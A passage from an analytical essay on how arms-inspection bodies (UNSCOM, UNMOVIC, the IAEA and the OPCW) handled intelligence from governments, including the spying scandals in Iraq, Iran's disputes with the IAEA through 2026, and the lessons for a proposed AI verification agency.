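On 6 January 1999, about three weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq, newspapers first reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam's security forces. They said this had helped the United States choose targets. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traces the reports to sources in Kofi Annan's office. American officials told TIME that Annan's staff wanted to discredit Butler, whose confrontational approach Annan disliked.

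The US government confirmed much of the story about the interception. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. They argued that UNSCOM had asked for the help, that UN resolutions called for it, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard the president and the weapons. But the government had kept material that might help it destabilise the regime. "Are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" one official asked TIME. Officials also defended keeping the material partly by saying it had little value.

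On 2 March the *Post* reported a separate operation. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories, and inspectors had to drive out to change the tapes. UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live in Baghdad, and in 1996 the United States supplied a system of radio relays. According to the *Post*, the technicians who installed it worked for American intelligence and hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that, unlike with the interception Washington had admitted, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the information they gathered had nothing to do with banned weapons.

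These differences affect who was responsible. Ekeus and Butler had approved the interception of the security forces' radio, so they could be criticised for taking the risk and for letting a member state keep some of the intelligence. If the *Post* was right about the antennas, UNSCOM was a victim, and requiring its chairman's approval would not have protected it. The White House refused to say whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM. Its spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment.

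Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said they had known nothing of the antennas. Annan added that he would have preferred everyone working for the UN to concentrate on disarmament, and Ekeus called the reported operation "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for Washington, but acknowledged to Scoblic that somebody might have added a circuit without his knowledge. "I cannot know what I didn't know," he said. He also complained that the attention to the Americans was one-sided, since staff from other countries had been passing reports to their own governments. He probably meant this to defend the United States, but it strengthens the case against using staff lent by governments.

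When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he accused the United States of holding UNSCOM back from confrontational inspections and cutting off intelligence. A few months later he also said that the CIA had taken over UNSCOM. Both complaints could be true, because a government that controls an inspectorate's information can use it for its own purposes and also slow the inspectors down. Ritter would neither confirm nor deny the story about the antennas. He said he had once noticed suspicious activity, apparently American and unknown to Ekeus, and had reported it to Duelfer. According to Ritter, Duelfer advised him to stop digging or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter put his concerns in a memo to Duelfer but did not go to Ekeus because, he said, he was an American "above all else".

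Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often to keep them out of places they had a right to enter. Its suspicions were harder to dismiss in June 1996, when an UNSCOM team that included nine CIA covert operatives was trying to inspect Special Republican Guard sites while the United States was backing a plot against Saddam within that unit. Ritter, who revealed this, says the operatives were doing UNSCOM's work and that he has no direct evidence that they helped the plotters. But Iraq knew of the plot in advance, and its officials could hardly be expected to believe the timing was a coincidence.

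No government has publicly settled who ordered the antennas or exactly what they collected. Ritter believes that American planners used his team's knowledge of a barracks in Tikrit to bomb it in December 1998, while Butler doubted that the Pentagon would need UNSCOM for this. American officials conceded to TIME that the 1998 devices had recorded details of possible targets, but said the information helped only moderately. Accounts also differ on whether the listening stopped when the inspectors left. TIME's sources said the devices went out in the UN's baggage, while the *Post* reported signs that the monitoring continued.

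### What ended UNSCOM

UNSCOM had stopped working in Iraq before the newspaper reports appeared. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the remaining staff left just before the December air strikes. Iraq had been concealing weapons since 1991, five years before inspectors first carried scanners. Butler blamed Iraq and a Security Council that no longer supported UNSCOM. Russia, China and France wanted to end the sanctions. They had commercial interests in Iraq, and Butler thought they were also uneasy about a world with only one superpower.

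Ritter objects that Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for seven years without destroying it, so something else must have changed. He points to a March 1997 speech by Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, which he understood to mean that sanctions would stay until Saddam fell, whatever Iraq did about its weapons. Such a policy would have left Iraq with little reason to cooperate, and the speech made UNSCOM look like an instrument of American policy. The speech may explain why Iraq became less willing to give way, though it cannot explain the obstruction before 1997.

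Spying may have made the obstruction worse. Blix suggested in The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs* that Iraq might have resisted because it knew some inspectors were telling their governments about military sites, which could later become bombing targets. This is the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe, in which openness about banned weapons also exposes a state's other defences. Iraq had both weapons programmes to hide and a real security reason to keep inspectors out, and outsiders could not easily tell which motive explained a refusal of access.

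The evidence therefore suggests that obstruction and the Council's divisions caused the breakdown in 1998. The spying had more effect on what came next. Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition, and the disclosures gave it an argument that UNSCOM's supporters found hard to answer. In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim called for inspections that would be "if anything, more intrusive", but it wanted the UN to employ the inspectors wherever possible. Most of the panel's members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Blix gave the scandal as one reason the Council replaced UNSCOM instead of reviving it.

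### UNMOVIC's redesign

The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). The new body inherited UNSCOM's rights of access, but Iraq could now have sanctions suspended if it cooperated for 120 days. Blix became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000.

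Blix's organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April, changed who employed the inspectors. Most would be UN staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Extra experts for particular inspections would get UN contracts and UNMOVIC training, and Blix had to approve any whose governments still paid them. The resolution also required recruitment from "the broadest possible geographical base". A small share of Iraq's oil sales under the UN's oil-for-food programme funded UNMOVIC. UNSCOM had drawn on the same revenue in its last years, but governments still paid many of its inspectors.

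Recruiting new people had a downside, since about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and UNMOVIC could not inspect anything in Iraq while it trained their successors. Former UNSCOM staff could apply for the new posts but had to compete with other candidates. The training covered Iraqi culture as well as weapons technology. Blix thought that UNSCOM had sometimes humiliated the Iraqis with "Rambo" inspections. UNSCOM's people had thought of his IAEA colleagues as diplomats in striped trousers. Blix also moved the teams' transit point to Cyprus from an American base in Bahrain, where UNSCOM teams had been briefed before inspections and questioned afterwards.

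Governments could give intelligence to UNMOVIC only through Blix or through one official in an Office for Outside Information. The official had to assess it critically and could share sensitive material only with people Blix named. Blix required intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, and explained that governments had to understand there was "no quid pro quo" (Powell 2004, *Seeking the Truth*). The rule addressed Iraq's fear that inspectors would report its conventional weapons to foreign agencies and that the weapons could then be bombed. Unlike UNSCOM, UNMOVIC could also buy commercial satellite images, so it depended a little less on governments.

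The rule was less strict in practice than it sounds. The plan allowed UNMOVIC to ask governments for clarification and to tell them what kind of information it wanted. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff had probably also informed governments of what they found at the sites those governments had suggested. Under a strict reading of the rule, the governments would have had to wait for his report to the Security Council. Blix thought the looser practice was reasonable, and it was probably necessary, because a government can't improve its tips if it never learns whether they were right. But telling a government what inspectors found at a military site can reveal more than whether the site contains banned weapons, so how well the rule protected Iraq depended on how much the inspectors said.

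Despite the redesign, Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It agreed to admit the inspectors only in September 2002, when the United States was preparing for war, and Blix considered the military build-up the main reason. Once inside, UNMOVIC had much better access than UNSCOM, and Iraq never refused it entry to a site. Some of the improvement may have come from a less humiliating style of inspection or from Iraqi confidence in the new staff, but nobody can say how much, because an invasion force was gathering nearby at the same time.

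### What UNMOVIC found in 2002 and 2003

Inspections began on 27 November 2002 and ended on 17 March 2003. The United Nations (2003) counted more than 550 inspections by the end of February, at about 350 sites, 44 of which inspectors had never visited. The inspectors gave no advance notice of any inspection and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew where they were going.

Governments suggested about 100 sites. UNMOVIC had time to visit about 30 and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Blix recalled that two of the tips, probably both British, led to illegally imported missile engines and a hidden collection of nuclear documents. Iraq should have declared the documents, but they contained nothing new. According to a later volume of the Iraq Inquiry, he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, in February 2003 that only three sites visited on the basis of intelligence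 had produced any result. British witnesses at the inquiry spoke more proudly of four hits in ten. The two counts may cover different sets of tips, and Blix objected to what counted as a hit. Governments had said they were certain that Iraq had weapons, and he thought they should have been able to say where some of those weapons were.

Inspectors made some of the other finds without tips. In January 2003 they discovered empty chemical warheads at a site Iraq had declared. They also concluded that the Al Samoud 2 missile was prohibited, because it had flown about 183 kilometres in a test and the limit was 150. Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision, and had destroyed 50 of the 75 it had declared as deployed by the time the inspectors left. In 2010 Blix recalled that about 70 had been destroyed, but his June 2003 briefing to the Council is the better source.

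As the threat of war grew, Iraq became more helpful. It dug up places where it said it had destroyed bombs in 1991, and UNMOVIC's experts concluded from the fragments that its account was fairly accurate. It also supplied the names of dozens of people who had taken part in the destruction, though inspectors had time to interview only a few. Blix's reports became more favourable in February and March. Critics accused him of changing his mind, and he replied that an observer ought to change his report when the facts change.

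In public, UNMOVIC said that it had found no evidence of continuing programmes or of significant quantities of banned items, apart from the Al Samoud 2. It added that many old items remained unaccounted for, but warned against concluding that they existed. The British government's dossier of September 2002 had been less careful. Blix noted that much of it drew on UNSCOM's lists of unresolved questions, but that it presented the missing weapons as real.

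The IAEA showed that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were forged. After the invasion, a large American-led search, headed first by David Kay and then by Charles Duelfer, found no stockpiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) stated that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in March 2003, and that further inspections could have covered every site the intelligence agencies suspected. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the main American assessment of 2002 had overstated the evidence or gone beyond it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

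Blix later wrote in The Independent that independent inspection had proved more reliable than national intelligence. The record supports this for UNMOVIC's reports, but his private view was as wrong as the governments'. Until shortly before the war, he believed that Iraq was probably hiding weapons. He was most suspicious about anthrax, partly because of a CIA finding that the Americans would not let UNMOVIC read. He kept this out of his conclusions because he could not check it, and said only that there might be such weapons. UNMOVIC did better than the governments because it reported what its inspectors could establish, and because Blix trusted the intelligence less after inspectors repeatedly found no weapons at the sites governments had suggested.

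### Did one-way flow discourage governments from sharing?

A one-way rule denies intelligence agencies the return they usually expect for what they give. Israel had received American photographs through UNSCOM, and the United States had received intercepts. Kay called the cooperation "a bargain with the devil", because agencies would sooner or later use their access for their own missions. But the bargain brought UNSCOM scanners, transcripts and the tip about the gyroscopes. A body that offers nothing in return might receive only what a government wants it to act on.

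The best evidence that governments held back information from UNMOVIC concerns the American list of suspect sites in Iraq. In March 2003 George Tenet, the CIA's director, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, both wrote that the United States had told the inspectors about every high- and medium-priority site. In January 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not shared them all, as Senator Carl Levin reported in the Congressional Record (2004). Democracy Now!'s *CIA Admits It Didn't Give Weapons Data to the UN* (2004) puts the number withheld at 21, and Levin gave the total on the list as 105. He accused the administration of withholding the sites to influence American opinion about the inspections.

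Neither Levin's accusation nor the gap itself shows that the one-way rule was to blame. Washington had also withheld material from UNSCOM, which gave it far more in return than UNMOVIC did, and it still shared about four fifths of its list with UNMOVIC. A government that wanted to prove Iraq guilty had a strong reason to share its best leads, because a find by UN inspectors would have convinced states that did not trust the CIA. UNMOVIC also told its suppliers something about the results, so they got some return. A government with less interest in the outcome might have been more reluctant to share, but Iraq is not a good test of that.

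The 21 sites held no stockpiles, so inspecting them would have changed little about what UNMOVIC found. It might still have affected the argument about war, since each empty site gave the Council another reason to doubt the intelligence.

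## The International Atomic Energy Agency: using intelligence supplied by member states

The inspectors in Iraq worked in one defeated country under orders from the Security Council. The IAEA, by contrast, has 180 member states, most of which accept inspections by treaty. Governments that suspect one another sit together on its 35-member Board of Governors, and any member state may offer the agency intelligence about another. The agency has used such intelligence since the early 1990s, so its record is relevant to proposals for an AI agency on the same model.

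### From declared material to undeclared activity

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It reports its nuclear material to the agency, and inspectors check that none is missing. For about twenty years, inspectors mostly counted the material that states had declared. In the 1980s, Iraq built a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities.

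Intelligence helped to uncover Iraq's nuclear programme after the Gulf War. American analysts had seen large saucer-shaped objects in images of Iraq but did not know what they were. According to Tucker's *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996), a human source helped an IAEA team identify them in June 1991 as calutrons, electromagnets that enrich uranium by a nearly forgotten method. That year the agency set up a unit to analyse open sources. It also told the Board about using information that states had collected by national means, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

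The agency soon used its new methods in North Korea, which had begun to admit inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had made undeclared plutonium. Two sites near its reactor looked like stores for nuclear waste, and the waste could show how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea had covered one of them with soil and said it was unrelated to nuclear work. But the agency had satellite images taken before the site was covered, and according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), they showed a structure like other radioactive waste stores. A speaker in a training talk published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalled that intelligence agencies still controlled such images at the time.

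On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, asked to visit both sites, and IAEA records show that North Korea refused. Later that month the agency showed American satellite photographs to the Board in a closed meeting. North Korea objected to the use of an enemy's intelligence and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, the IAEA's term for breaking a safeguards agreement, and reported it to the Security Council. The Board probably found the photographs persuasive because they supported a suspicion raised by the agency's own samples, but the photographs did not get inspectors into the sites.

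In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and access. A state that accepts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. Inspectors can also make snap visits to undeclared places (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). Hibbs (2014) argues in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that without the protocol the agency cannot be confident that a state has declared everything. But the states that worry others most can decline it or stop applying it. Iran began applying it in 2016 and stopped in 2021, and the nuclear deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia reached in July 2026 does not require it.

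The agency also came to depend less on governments for satellite imagery. By 2014 it had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers, and its analysts searched trade databases, patents and scientific papers for signs of undeclared work.

### How the agency handles a tip

The agency's statute invites members to give it whatever information they think would help. Its staff use the term "third-party information" for anything a state, organisation or private person volunteers about another state. They receive very little of it compared with other information. In 2014 states sent about 700,000 entries a year from their nuclear accounts, and only about 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear-related goods.

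If a government hands over an invoice suggesting that another state has bought pumps for a secret enrichment plant, staff register it in a computer system separate from the agency's others, and only colleagues who need it for their work may read it. Specialists assess whether the source is credible, the pumps would suit enrichment, and the purchase matters for safeguards. They then compare the invoice with everything else they have on the suspected state, including its declarations, inspection results and satellite pictures of the delivery address.

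If the suspicion remains, the agency first approaches the accused state. It may write to ask for an explanation, carry out an inspection, or use the Additional Protocol to visit a place the state has not declared. If the state refuses or its answers make no sense, the agency can demand a special inspection, as it did in North Korea. The director general may then report to the Board, which can refer the state to the Security Council. According to the IAEA, most cases end with its concern resolved, and some tips have proved not to be credible.

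Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked at the agency, published a critical assessment in December 2015. They saw a structural weakness in the lack of a transparent process for authenticating intelligence and sharing it with the accused state and the Board, according to Jenkins in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Governments that supply intelligence also make it harder to authenticate. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) notes that a government will degrade its photographs before handing them over, to hide how good its cameras are.

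Carnegie and Carson provide the best evidence for keeping the process secret. They collected data on intelligence that states gave the agency and found that states shared more after it began protecting that intelligence better, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The second result is less convincing than the first, because the Additional Protocol and commercial satellites arrived in the same period and could also have discouraged secret building. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge one drawback of the arrangement, which is that it gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the agency.

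### The Niger documents

The agency's best-known success in handling a tip was rejecting one. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress, citing Britain, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The agency asked the United States for its evidence and in February received documents about a sale of uranium by Niger. American officials had got the documents from another government. When they passed them on, they told inspectors they had "questions regarding some specific claims" but were still concerned, according to the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a declassified note.

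The agency discussed the charge with Iraq and Niger. VOA reported that the agency also compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of real letters from Niger's government. The mistakes were obvious. According to sources quoted by CNN (2003), one letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. Another, dated October 2000, was on the paper of a 1980s military government and bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. In its note four days later, the CIA did not dispute this.

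Few tips are so easy to test. The documents supposedly came from a particular office, which could supply genuine letters for comparison. Nobody can check a page from a secret weapons laboratory this way, because the laboratory's owner will deny that it exists. Russia, which doubted the American case, also helped the agency. Hibbs reports that in 2002 it supplied information supporting the agency's view that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

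### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour. More than seven months later, on 24 April 2008, the United States told the agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued that day, added that North Korea had helped build it and that it was not meant for peaceful purposes. According to the United States, the reactor had not begun operating and contained no nuclear material.

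ElBaradei promised to investigate Syria but also criticised its accusers. In a statement published by the IAEA (2008), he said Syria had a duty to report any reactor it planned. He deplored that the information had come late and said Israel's use of force had undermined "the due process of verification". He sent a team to Syria in June, but by then the Syrians had demolished what was left of the building and put up another in its place.

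The delay left the agency with much weaker evidence than it might have had. A news story quoted ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, as saying that the site had been a reactor, but the IAEA's spokesperson denied that the agency had reached a definite conclusion. In May 2011 the agency reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month. The inquiry then stalled as Syria fell into civil war. In September 2014, according to The Moscow Times (2014), Russia tried and failed to take Syria off the Board's agenda, with most countries abstaining.

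Tipping off the agency earlier might not have led to a better outcome, because it would have had to question Syria first, and Syria could have refused access while it removed equipment. A government that fears such a delay, and can bomb the building, may see little reason to involve inspectors. But if it withholds its intelligence until after an attack, it gives up the chance to have an impartial body confirm it, and other states have to decide whether to believe the attacker.

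### Iran and the evidence it could not see

In 2005 the United States gave the agency documents that reportedly came from an Iranian laptop and described work on explosives, uranium processing and a missile warhead. The agency called this file the "alleged studies". More than ten member states eventually contributed intelligence on Iran's possible weapons work, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Verification Challenge*.

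Iran agreed in August 2007 to a plan for answering the agency's outstanding questions. It called the documents forgeries and asked to see the originals. The agency had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the states that supplied it had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies. ElBaradei asked them to let him share more, since Iran could hardly answer detailed questions about documents it had not read. The agency was treating Iran less fairly than a court would treat a defendant, and it could do little about this without breaking its promises to those states.

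The same problem arose at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. A member state's intelligence suggested that Iran had built a steel chamber there for explosives tests related to a nuclear bomb. *Pretty in Pink* (Butt, 2013) complained that the agency would not share this information even with Iran, and reported Kelley's view that the story was technically far-fetched. Iran had reasons to keep the details secret, but so did its accusers, because a precise description of the chamber might have revealed who had seen it.

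Amano published a long summary of the weapons evidence in November 2011. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative, called its publication "untimely and inappropriate", TASS reported. A year later, officials from a country that wanted to stop Iran's programme leaked a graph of nuclear yield calculations to the press. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine. If so, the leak pressured the agency to accept evidence that its own specialists had not agreed was genuine.

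In his final assessment in 2015, Amano concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and had done some work later. The Board closed the file that December as part of a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. In 2018, Israel seized a large archive from a warehouse outside Tehran. According to IAI, an Italian research institute, the archive covered a weapons plan that Iran had carried out from 1999 to 2003, mostly as feasibility studies. Iran's complaint about procedure had been fair, but its denial of any weapons work was not credible.

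IAI also describes how Israel released parts of the archive gradually to keep up pressure on Iran, repeatedly prompting the agency to start new checks. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at places Iran had not declared and found particles of processed uranium. This was the right way to use a tip from a government with a stake in the outcome, because the agency based its finding on the samples rather than on Israel's word. However, Israel still influenced where and when the agency looked.

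### The argument over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The Iran case led other governments to ask how the agency used intelligence about them. They questioned the "state-level concept" in particular, a new way of planning inspections. Under the older system, two countries with the same kind of reactor got the same number of visits. Under the new one, the agency's staff look at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, work out how it might obtain material for a bomb, and concentrate on those routes. A country with an Additional Protocol and a clean record may get fewer visits than its neighbour. By 2014 the agency had tailored its inspections in this way for 53 states.

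Hibbs blames part of the dispute on poor communication by the agency's specialists, who kept renaming their reforms and rarely explained them. One name was "information-driven safeguards", which Russian diplomats changed to "intelligence-driven". In September 2012 member states asked Amano for an explanation. Iran's ambassador, who claimed to represent more than a hundred non-aligned countries, told the Board that Western governments wanted unrestricted access to "the national security domain" of developing states.

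Russia had several grievances. American intelligence had surprised it in 2009 by revealing Fordow, Iran's secret enrichment plant. Russia also disliked how the IAEA had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. Hibbs adds that many of the senior staff who shaped the reforms had come from American government laboratories and agencies. Their backgrounds would have worried a rival government even if they had all acted impartially.

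In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) said Russia wanted the agency's staff to use third-party information only if it was supplied officially and openly. Russia also wanted them to disclose its source and defend it before the Board, where the accused state could answer. He warned that national intelligence services might use the agency to check their own reports and turn its safeguards department "into their branch".

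The warning was reasonable, and UNMOVIC had adopted its one-way rule partly to prevent this. But few governments would hand over secret intelligence on Berdennikov's terms, so his proposal would have stopped most tips. Hibbs reminded a Moscow audience that Russia itself had supplied information on South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s and on Iraq in 2002. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, saw a larger danger in challenges to the agency's authority to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. She defended the legal basis for that authority in Rockwood (2014), *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. A passage reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative calls these challenges the "most disconcerting" part of the debate.

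Amano's staff held six technical meetings with member states in 2014, and in August he sent the Board a report of more than 60 pages. He promised that the new approach would create no new rights or duties, that political considerations would play no part, and that counting nuclear material would remain the core of the work. Staff would study how a state could get material for a bomb but not how it might design one. The Board took note of the report. In September the agency's General Conference, which includes all its members, adopted a resolution by consensus that required close consultation with each state and the state's agreement to practical arrangements for inspections.

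Russia called this a serious improvement but did not get the rule it wanted on intelligence. The agency may still use all relevant information, and its staff still decide what to believe. The consensus settled how the agency would plan inspections but not the dispute over secret evidence, which Berdennikov said the next month was the first point that needed more work.

### The Board's finding and the attacks of June 2025

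On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, all part of a programme that had run until the early 2000s. He also reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Hibbs (2020) had warned in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* that disagreement between Russia and the United States on the Board might hinder verification in Iran.

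That same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined on 22 June, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on steps to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed another resolution against the country.

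Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext for the attack through Grossi's report. The Board's finding came a day before the bombing, and Israel cited Iran's nuclear work to justify it. But Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, more than six months before Grossi's report. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend, but it probably did not cause it. Iranian media also alleged that the agency had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which later killed some of them. No independent investigation has confirmed that the agency passed on the names.

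A few days into the bombing, Grossi told an interviewer that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry replied that Grossi had said so too late.

### War and a memorandum in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were among the places hit in the war. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that provided for up to 60 days of talks on a final deal. Global Issues' *US-Iran deal* (2026) reports that Grossi said the memorandum recognised the agency's "indispensable role". Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026) reports that he had told reporters a few days earlier that he would need the Board's permission to verify any agreement. The agency therefore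 could not agree to help on its own authority, even though its adversary, Iran, and its strongest supporter, the United States, both wanted it to.

The memorandum did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. In September Iran told the agency that normal inspections under attack were "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Grossi appealed to the Security Council in October and said Iran was legally obliged to allow access. In November he reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

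The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. The agency put Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Under its own guidelines the agency should check such material every month, but it has not checked this stock since June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented a visit. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country confused cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

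The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's "firm commitment" to resume inspections when conditions allow. Iran says they cannot proceed now because the American president keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to protect the information the agency held. The agency suggested a gradual return to inspections.

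### Can independence protect inspectors?

ElBaradei gave about as strong a proof of independence as an inspector can when he publicly told the Security Council that evidence supplied by the United States, the most powerful member, was false. His inspectors still had to leave Iraq, and the United States invaded thirteen days after he spoke. But the episode protected the agency's reputation. ElBaradei and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005, and Hibbs thinks his judgement on Iraq was part of the reason.

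Iran's case is harder to resolve because independence would not remove the danger Iran describes. An honest inspector still has to report how much uranium a country has and where it is. The agency sends these reports to its member states, which include the United States and Israel. They also reach the press: Reuters and the Associated Press had both seen the confidential report of 13 November 2026 by the day it went out. As in Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff, a government planning an air strike could learn something useful from such reports even if no one at the agency colluded with it.

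Iran may be using the danger of being bombed as an excuse to refuse inspections. Uncertainty about its uranium gives it something to bargain with, and if it has moved the material to a secret place, it would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away. But as with Iraq, a real fear of attack could explain the refusal just as well.

Better secrecy would help a little. The agency could put less detail in the reports it sends to every member, though states voting on a finding would then know less about the evidence. The agency cannot offer the safety from attack that Iran says it wants most. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Because of that promise, they have exchanged lists of the installations and their locations every January since 1992.

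## Chemical weapons investigators and the North Korea sanctions panel: working against a major power's objection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, had to win over companies as well as governments. It checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. A factory that makes pesticides or plastics may use some of the same chemicals and equipment as a weapons plant, so inspectors have to visit private firms that have done nothing wrong. The firms feared that inspectors would learn their recipes and pass them to competitors.

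### Trade secrets and managed access

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets inspectors take away only the information they need and lets staff see it only if their work requires it. Governments that receive confidential information from the organisation must protect it at the same level. A special commission settles disputes over leaks. But the annex frees the organisation from liability for what its staff disclose, so a firm that lost a formula to a dishonest inspector could not claim compensation from the OPCW.

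A visit to a plant begins with a briefing of up to three hours, according to a guide for companies by India's National Authority for the CWC. The company explains what the plant does and which areas or records it wants to restrict. Inspectors may then look around, ask questions and check documents. Under managed access, the host can clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. If it hides something the inspectors need to see, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way. For example, a company with a secret catalyst might cover the control panel but let inspectors see that the pipes could not withstand the chemicals used to make nerve agents.

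The inspectors can also test a sample without learning everything in it. Their software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and displays only the matches. This method resembles confidential computing but is older and simpler, and it works because the OPCW knows in advance which chemicals it is looking for.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

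Routine visits cover only sites that states have declared. To reach undeclared sites, any member may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty text published by FAS, an American scientists' organisation, requires the accuser to specify the site and the suspected violation. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members, meaning at least 31, vote to do so within 12 hours.

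Several draft AI agreements copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, but no state has requested one. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but has never asked for a challenge inspection there. The OPCW has only practised these inspections, in exercises with willing hosts. Its staff cannot start one themselves, however strong their suspicions.

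An accuser has several reasons not to request an inspection. It has to reveal some of what it knows, and the host then has up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before it must let them inside the site. The inspectors can check vehicles leaving in the meantime, but a small laboratory could be clean by the time they get in. If they found nothing, the accused state would claim that the inspectors had cleared it. It might also demand an inspection in return. The United States prepared for that in 1998, when Congress allowed the president to refuse inspections for national security reasons, although the convention has no such exception.

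The convention also encourages members to try consultation first, and quiet questions do less diplomatic damage than a public accusation. Challenge inspections may therefore have gone unused partly because milder methods worked. Syria is the hardest case to explain this way. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack in Douma. OPCW investigators were already on their way to Douma, so a challenge inspection there would have added little. It might have been more useful at Syria's undeclared stores, which inspectors began to reach only after the government fell.

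### The vote of June 2018

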